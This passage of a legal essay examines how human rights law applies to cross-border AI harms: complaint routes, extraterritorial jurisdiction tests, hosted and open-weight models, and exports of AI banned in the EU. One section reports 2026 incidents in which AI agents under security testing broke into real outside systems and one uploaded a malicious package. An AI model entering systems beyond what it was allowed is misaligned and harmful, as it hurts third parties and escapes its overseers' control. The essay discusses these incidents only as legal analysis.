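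The European Social Charter has a different procedure, the collective complaint. Mia could not use it herself, but a trade union or a recognised international organisation could complain about her country's treatment of children in general, relying on the Charter's provisions on health and the protection of children. The complainant would not need to find a victim or go to the national courts first. In *Marangopoulos Foundation for Human Rights v. Greece*, which the Council of Europe cites in its AI handbook, the European Committee of Social Rights decided in 2005 that a state can be responsible as a regulator even if it does not run the harmful business.

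| | European Court of Human Rights | UN committees | Collective complaint under the Social Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain? | Victims | Victims or their representatives | Trade unions, employers' organisations and certain other organisations |
| National remedies first? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time limit | Four months | Usually one year for the children's and economic rights committees; no fixed limit for the Human Rights Committee, but it may reject very late complaints | None |
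| Which states? | All 46 Council of Europe members | Those that have accepted the procedure | A minority of Council of Europe members |
| Outcome | Binding judgment, often with compensation | Non-binding views, which may recommend compensation | Findings on the state's law and practice, normally without compensation for individuals |

Mia should choose between the European Court of Human Rights and the UN before filing, because the Court rejects a complaint that is substantially the same as one the applicant has already submitted to another international body. The Court's *Article 34/35* lists a recent case that raised this issue, *Réka Kiss and Others v. Hungary* (October 2026), about strikes in schools. She should choose the Court if she wants compensation. A children's organisation could meanwhile bring a collective complaint about companion chatbots, if her state accepts such complaints.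 This would probably not block Mia's case, because she would not be a party to the organisation's complaint.

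## When a model is built in one country and does harm in another

The company that runs Mia's chatbot is on another continent, so two governments could have protected her. The affected state, where she lives, owes her the usual duty to protect, but its regulator may struggle to enforce anything against a foreign company. The state of origin, where the company has its staff and servers, could order it to change the chatbot. It is uncertain whether that state owes her any duty, because a human rights treaty gives a state duties only towards people within its jurisdiction.

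Courts and committees disagree about when a person in another country is within a state's jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state controls her or the place where she is. The Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child ask whether the state controls the activity that harmed her, which is much easier for someone harmed by AI to show.

### What the affected state must do

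A state has to protect its residents even if the developer is foreign. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), separatists had imprisoned four men in a region that the Moldovan government no longer controlled. The European Court of Human Rights held that Moldova still had to take the diplomatic, economic and legal measures within its power to protect the prisoners' rights. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot inspect a foreign developer's servers must use the powers it does have to protect its residents.

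The state where the harm occurs has the most power over organisations on its own territory. If a foreign company's software misidentifies which patients need urgent care, the health regulator can order local hospitals to stop using it, whether or not the developer cooperates. A chatbot that people use directly from their phones is harder to control, because there may be no local deployer to inspect.

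A state can set conditions for foreign AI services to enter its market. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that people there use. Foreign developers of high-risk systems and of most general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. A state with a smaller market has less leverage, because a developer may leave rather than redesign its product.

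On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority called this answer completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

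The authority was enforcing data protection law, not a human rights treaty. But a claimant in another country could use the case to show what a regulator with adequate powers can do. The case also shows the limits of blocking, since people in Italy could still reach the chatbot through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and DeepSeek had published its model for anyone to download.

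Blocking can also violate users' rights. A Turkish court blocked a whole website-hosting service to suppress one site. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court found that the block violated freedom of expression because it also cut off unrelated sites. A government worried about a chatbot's conversations with children should therefore consider narrower measures, such as age checks, before blocking the service for everyone.

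### Fines and cooperation

Regulators can also fine foreign companies. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks. Collecting a fine is difficult if the company has no office or assets in the country. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million and noted that earlier fines from other European authorities had not changed the company's conduct.

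The affected state may therefore need help from the state of origin. Its regulator might need the foreign developer's test results, for example, or its police might need the record of a conversation. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights pointed out that protecting human rights in a borderless digital environment requires international cooperation.

Within Europe, a state can breach a human rights treaty by refusing to help with another state's investigation. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), gunmen killed three members of a family in Cyprus, and the suspects fled to the Turkish-controlled north of the island. Turkey returned Cyprus's extradition requests without a reply. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey's failure to cooperate violated its duty to investigate under the right to life.

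If a chatbot user died in Spain and the company's records were in France, Spanish prosecutors could ask France for them. *Güzelyurtlu* suggests that France could not ignore the request, at least if French authorities had also opened an investigation into the death. A request to the United States could rely on the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which covers electronic evidence and which the United States, unlike China, has joined.

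### Control over territory or people

In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal argued before the European Court of Human Rights that emissions from Portugal and 32 other states were worsening the heatwaves and wildfires that affected them. The Grand Chamber rejected the whole complaint. Portugal had jurisdiction because the applicants lived there, but they had not tried its courts first. The other states had no jurisdiction over the applicants.

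The Court treats jurisdiction as mainly territorial, with two principal exceptions. A state has jurisdiction over people in a foreign area that it effectively controls, usually after military action. It also has jurisdiction over individuals abroad under the authority or control of its agents, for instance because soldiers have detained them. None of the other states controlled Portugal or the applicants in either way.

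The young people proposed a different test, under which a state would have jurisdiction if it controlled their "Convention interests", such as their life and health. The European Court of Human Rights agreed with them that states have ultimate control over the public and private activities on their territory that produce emissions, and that these activities affect people elsewhere, who have no vote in the country responsible. It also agreed that the threat was existential.

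The Court still rejected the test. It reasoned that jurisdiction over people abroad requires control over the people themselves, and that control over something that affects their interests is not enough. It also feared that states could not foresee whom they had to protect, because climate change affects almost everyone, and that the Convention would become "a global climate-change treaty". The Court thought it would be artificial to limit the new test to people within the Convention's member states.

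The ruling is a serious obstacle for someone harmed by a foreign AI system. Suppose a French developer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a woman in Norway. France could regulate the developer, and its officials might know about the fault. But the Court has repeatedly held that a state does not have jurisdiction over a person abroad just because it can take a decision that affects her.

Her lawyer could try to distinguish the climate case. The European Court of Human Rights stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming, housing and transport, and that nobody can easily trace a particular injury abroad to one country. The chatbot, by contrast, comes from one company, which has a record of what the chatbot wrote. The Court also left open whether a state might have jurisdiction over more localised environmental harm across a border. But these differences would not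 answer the Court's objection of principle, because France still would not control the woman.

She could get some protection by suing the developer in France. The Court held in an earlier case that Italy had to give a fair hearing to relatives who sued in Italian courts over deaths in a NATO air strike on Yugoslavia. France would also have to give her a fair hearing, but that duty would not extend to regulating the chatbot.

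The Court said its approach left no gap because each state remains responsible for its own share of the harm. That answer is less convincing for AI than for climate change. Norway can cut its own emissions alone, but it may be unable to test a French model if the developer refuses to hand it over. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) finds the ruling consistent with the Court's earlier judgments but argues that it exposes a gap in protection.

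### A possible opening for privacy

Seven months before the climate ruling, the European Court decided a case that could help some people abroad. Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, who lived in Berlin, suspected that British intelligence agencies had collected their messages through bulk interception. A British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because the two men were outside the United Kingdom.

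In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the Court held that the interference with the applicants' privacy took place in the United Kingdom because the agencies intercepted, searched and used their messages there. It compared this to searching a person's house while they are abroad. The applicants therefore fell under the United Kingdom's ordinary territorial jurisdiction, and the Court found a violation of Article 8.

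AI companies also process the private data of people in other countries. Suppose a counselling app sends a Kenyan user's messages to a data centre in Ireland, where the company uses them to train a new model without her consent. She could argue that Ireland had to protect her privacy because the interference took place there.

The Irish government would answer that the state's own agencies intercepted the messages in *Wieder*. The judgment did not decide whether a state must protect foreigners' data from a private company. The objection is serious, but it is not conclusive because the Court normally decides jurisdiction before it considers what kind of duty the state owes.

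*Wieder* would help her much less if the chatbot's replies led her to injure herself, because the injury would happen in Kenya, whereas a company can misuse her data in Ireland. The case might therefore support claims about surveillance, training data and leaked conversations, but not most claims about physical harm or lost jobs.

### Control over the harmful activity

The Inter-American Court had adopted a broader test in 2017, in response to a request from Colombia, which was concerned that large building projects might damage the Caribbean Sea. Colombia suggested that a regional environmental treaty might extend its members' human rights jurisdiction across the whole sea. The Court rejected that idea but found another basis for protecting people abroad.

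In paragraphs 101 to 104 of *Advisory Opinion OC-23/17* (2017), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that people harmed across a border are within the jurisdiction of the state of origin if two conditions are met. An act that originated on the state's territory must be causally linked to the violation of their rights, and the state must have effective control over the activity that caused the damage. The Court reasoned that the state of origin is the one in a position to prevent the harm.

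The commentary *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* describes this link as a third basis for jurisdiction, alongside control over territory and control over people. Unlike those two, it does not require a state to send anyone abroad. It also brings jurisdiction closer to due diligence, which, as Roma Tre University explains, already depends on influence over the source of a risk.

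The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the Inter-American test in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children from around the world had complained about the climate policies of Argentina and four other countries. The Committee considered that Argentina had effective control over emissions from its territory because it could regulate their sources and enforce its regulations.

Almost every functioning state has that kind of control over the companies on its territory, so the outcome depends mostly on the other conditions. The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable when the state acted or failed to act. It must also be objectively measurable and "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. A country is not excused just because many others also contributed to the harm.

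Suppose a Brazilian company runs a credit-scoring service for banks in Angola, and the service marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Brazil could require the company to test for bias. Discrimination in automated lending is a well-known risk, and investigators could count the refused loans. If the Inter-American Court applied its reasoning about environmental harm to discrimination, the rejected applicants would probably be within Brazil's jurisdiction.

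Both decisions help claimants only in part. OC-23/17 is an advisory opinion about the environment, and in it the Inter-American Court said that states exercise jurisdiction abroad only in exceptional cases. The children in *Sacchi* established jurisdiction but lost because they had not used the national courts first, as University College Cork's *Case Law Database* records. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights considered both decisions and declined to follow them because they rest on an idea of jurisdiction that it does not recognise in its own judgments.

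### What the UN texts ask of states of origin

Under Principle 2 of the Guiding Principles, states should make clear that they expect companies based on their territory to respect human rights throughout their operations, including abroad. Ruggie's commentary adds that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what these companies do in other countries, but does not generally forbid it either, as long as the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction.

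Six years later, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights took a firmer view in General Comment 24, writing that states must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by companies they can control, including those incorporated in the country or with their main place of business there. A state may be in breach if reasonable measures could have prevented a foreseeable violation, even if other causes contributed to it.

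General Comment 36 contains a similar duty under the right to life. If activities on a state's territory have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on people's lives elsewhere, the state must have laws and other measures to ensure that those activities are consistent with that right. The Human Rights Committee expressly included the activities of companies. A model that gave people abroad instructions for making a nerve agent could fall within this duty, but it would be hard to show that the impact was "direct" if the instructions were only one of many steps towards an attack.

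The Human Rights Committee has applied such statements cautiously. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), Palestinian villagers complained that two companies registered in Canada were building an Israeli settlement on their land. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to ensure that its companies do not impair rights abroad. But it found the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not sufficiently shown how Canada's obligations, the companies' actions and the alleged violations were connected.

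The United States rejects the basis for these duties. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government has long argued that a person must satisfy both conditions. The International Court of Justice disagreed in a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. But that opinion concerned a state exercising power abroad through its soldiers, which is different from failing to regulate a software company at home.

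### The duty not to harm other states

States also owe duties to one another. Fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in Washington State, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice stated the broader rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

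This duty applies even when the people harmed are outside the state of origin's jurisdiction. It is part of customary international law, so it binds countries that have not joined the relevant human rights treaties. However, the claim belongs to the affected state, so Mia could not bring one herself, and her government might decide that a dispute with a major trading partner was not worth the trouble.

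The International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. A state that licenses or subsidises fossil fuel production may also be in breach.

The court found a similar obligation in the Paris Agreement. According to CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries*, the court relied on the Law of the Sea Tribunal's climate opinion to conclude that states must exercise due diligence over private activities when they take measures to cut emissions. CWRRR adds that the duty covers damage to areas outside any state's territory, such as the high seas.

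The International Court of Justice (ICJ)'s advisory opinion on climate change contains few details about how to regulate companies. A University of Auckland commentary notes that the opinion's coverage of private actors is relatively limited, but suggests that this may strengthen it by keeping the focus on governments. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* contrasts it with OC-32/25, the Inter-American Court's climate opinion from three weeks earlier, which sets out companies' responsibilities in much more detail. The ICJ also did not settle how far human rights treaties protect people in other countries.

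For AI, the difficulty is deciding what kinds of harm count. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm through "physical consequences". They would probably cover an AI system that shut down a neighbouring country's power grid, but they would not cover a hiring model that rejected that country's citizens.

States also disagree about whether the duty applies fully to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. The Netherlands considers due diligence a binding obligation in cyberspace. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule.

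### Assessing effects abroad

A state may have to study a decision's effects abroad even if it owes no duty to the people there. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), environmental groups and young activists challenged ten licences that Norway had granted to 13 companies in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Most of the emissions would come from customers burning the fuel in other countries.

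The European Court held that before a state authorises such a project, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment based on the best available science. The assessment must at least estimate the project's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. The state must also consult the public while the options are still open. Norway had postponed part of the assessment until companies applied to start production. The Court unanimously found no violation, because the authorities could still assess the emissions fully at that stage and refuse permission.

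The judgment is consistent with *Duarte Agostinho* because oil burnt in another country also warms the climate in Norway. People in Norway were entitled to an assessment of everything that would affect them, wherever it happened. A similar argument would work for an AI model whose use abroad could harm people in the country where it was built. If criminals abroad could use a Swedish developer's model to attack Swedish hospitals, people in Sweden could ask their government to consider foreign sales when it assessed the risk.

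This argument would not help a job applicant in Brazil whom the Swedish model rejected, because her loss has no effect in Sweden. It may also be hard to apply to AI models. Norway had to license the oil companies before they could drill, so it could carry out an assessment before deciding, but most governments do not authorise AI models and may have no such decision to make. The argument is strongest where a government does make a decision, such as whether to approve an export or pay for a new data centre.

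### A hosted model used abroad

A company that hosts a model runs it on computers the company owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet. The company can correct a fault for every user at once, refuse service in a particular country or shut the model down. The state of origin can order the company to do any of these things for as long as the service operates.

This continuing control makes hosted models the clearest case for the Inter-American test. If the state of origin had received reports that a chatbot was encouraging children abroad to hurt themselves, the harm would be foreseeable and significant, and the state could not argue that events were beyond its control. Under the European test, it would probably owe the children nothing, except perhaps some protection of the data that the company processed on its territory.

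If the company has its headquarters in one country and its servers in another, both countries could have effective control under the Inter-American test. The country with the headquarters can give orders to the managers, and the country with the servers can inspect or disconnect the machines. The headquarters country would usually have the greater duty, because the managers decide how the model behaves and can move it to servers elsewhere.

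### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's knowledge. Users can also retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies that people already have.

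The government of the state of origin might therefore argue that it has no effective control over the harm. A claimant could reply that the relevant activity is the release, not the later use. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child judges foreseeability at the time of the state's act or omission, when the government could still have required tests or forbidden publication. Similarly, a state can stop a factory owner from pouring chemicals into a river, even though the owner cannot recover them afterwards.

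Causation is a better defence for the state of origin. Suppose a man in another country downloads a model, retrains it on extremist writings and uses it to plan a bombing. He has made several independent decisions, and he might have used a different model if this one had not existed. The state of origin is more plausibly responsible if the developer's own tests had shown that the original model gave detailed bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked.

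A duty to prevent open releases would also have drawbacks for people abroad. A hospital in a poorer country can run a downloaded model without paying a foreign company or sending it patients' records, and local researchers can examine the model for bias. A more reasonable due diligence duty would require testing before release, and a ban only for models with dangerous abilities that no safeguard could contain.

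The affected state gains little from blocking a website once the weights are in circulation. It can still regulate the hospitals and employers that use the model and prosecute people who commit crimes with it. It would need much the same measures if the developer were local.

### An agent that enters foreign computer systems

An AI agent can carry out tasks on its own, such as writing and running software. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

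CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, in which one of its models entered another company's systems. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) that a Google model had done the same.

Suppose a developer in the United States runs such a test, and the agent breaks into a clinic's computers in Germany and copies patients' files. The agent does this without any customer or user in between, unlike a hiring tool or a published model. Investigators can identify the test, the company and the victims. The developer could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the test from the internet, and the US government could have required the developer to do so.

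On these facts, the Inter-American test would be fairly easy to satisfy, although an intrusion that exposed no personal information might not be significant enough to meet it. After the disclosures of 2026, a government could hardly claim that such an accident was unforeseeable, though that defence might have succeeded for the first incident.

The duty between states also fits this situation better than the others, because the agent used one country as a base for entering computers in another. But *Corfu Channel* requires knowledge. If the American authorities knew nothing about the test, Germany would have to show that they should have known and persuade the United States that the duty applies to computer networks.

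The patients' claim would probably still fail the European Court's jurisdiction test if the developer were in another European country. The Court has found jurisdiction over some acts abroad by a state's own agents, such as a targeted killing, but a private company's software is not a state agent. The result could be different if a government institute tested the model, because the institute's conduct would be the state's own. The Court would still ask whether the state controlled the patients.

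Germany would have its own duties to the patients. It would have to investigate the intrusion, ask for the test records and check whether the clinic had protected its files properly.

| | Affected state | State of origin, under the European Court's test | State of origin, under the Inter-American test | Duty between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Must protect users; can set conditions, fine or block | Probably no jurisdiction, except perhaps over data processed on its territory | Probably yes, if the harm is foreseeable and significant | Possible for serious physical harm; doubtful for discrimination |
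| Open weights | Must regulate local users; blocking achieves little | Probably no jurisdiction | Possibly, for the decision to allow release; causation is difficult | Possible if the state knew of a grave danger before release |
| Agent that enters foreign systems | Must investigate and seek evidence abroad | Probably no jurisdiction if a private company ran the agent | Probably yes, if the intrusion caused significant harm | The best fit, but states dispute the rule for computer networks |

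### Exporting what is banned at home

The EU's AI Act largely bans the use of AI to infer pupils' emotions in schools, but it does not stop a European company from selling the same software to schools elsewhere. The Act's bans apply only to systems sold, put into service or used in the EU. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights calls this a "double standard" and notes that critics had already found one in other EU legislation. EU law has also allowed companies to export pesticides that European farmers may not use.

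Export controls close part of the gap. Under a 2021 EU regulation on exports with both civilian and military uses, authorities can require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights violations. They could use this power to stop the sale of a system for tracking dissidents, but it would be less likely to cover classroom software that detects which pupils look bored.

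The foreign pupils are outside the jurisdiction of the company's home state under the European Court's test, but they would have a strong argument under the test in *Sacchi*. All EU member states are parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the state could forbid the sale, and the EU's ban shows that it foresaw the harm. The pupils would still have to prove that the software had harmed them significantly.

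European governments could reply that other countries are entitled to make their own laws, and that an export ban would impose European values on them. The objection is reasonable where a rule reflects local conditions, such as a requirement to use an EU technical standard. It is weaker where the EU banned a practice it considered incompatible with fundamental rights, because people outside the EU have those rights too, including a child's right to privacy at school.

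### Would the duty have any limits?

The main objection to the Inter-American test is that it could give a state duties to people around the world. A popular chatbot has users in nearly every country, so a small state with one successful developer might owe duties to hundreds of millions of people. Its officials could not consult them or learn about conditions everywhere they live. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights feared that states would face this kind of "untenable level of uncertainty".

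Supporters of the broader test answer that the duty would cover only what the state can regulate. A government would have to take reasonable measures over developers on its own territory, and only against significant harm that it could foresee. It would not have to supervise foreign schools or hospitals. It often needs the same measures to protect its own residents. If a state already requires a developer to test a chatbot for dangerous advice, protecting foreign users as well may take little extra work.

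The reply is more convincing for AI than for climate change. Nearly everyone causes emissions, whereas relatively few companies develop the most capable models, and officials know who they are. But limiting the activities does not by itself limit how many people are affected or how they use a model. A court would also have to require a meaningful causal link, or it would trace every misuse of a general-purpose model to the country where its developer works.

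The limit would be clearer if each state answered for the decisions it can best control. The state of origin would be responsible for how developers test, release and correct their models, and the affected state for how local employers, hospitals and other deployers use them. Brazil would then have to ensure that the credit-scoring company tested its service for ethnic bias, and Angola that its banks let rejected applicants challenge the result.

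The European Court could not adopt this approach without abandoning its rule that a state must control the person. It might move gradually, for instance by extending *Wieder* to private companies or by finding jurisdiction over a localised harm. Until then, people in the state of origin are best placed to complain about risks that cross borders. The catastrophe that Druzin and colleagues fear would also kill people in the country where the system was built, so residents could demand protection without raising the question of jurisdiction abroad. Foreigners would benefit from the same safeguards, but they could not rely on residents' complaints to protect them from discrimination or bad medical advice that affects only users in other countries.
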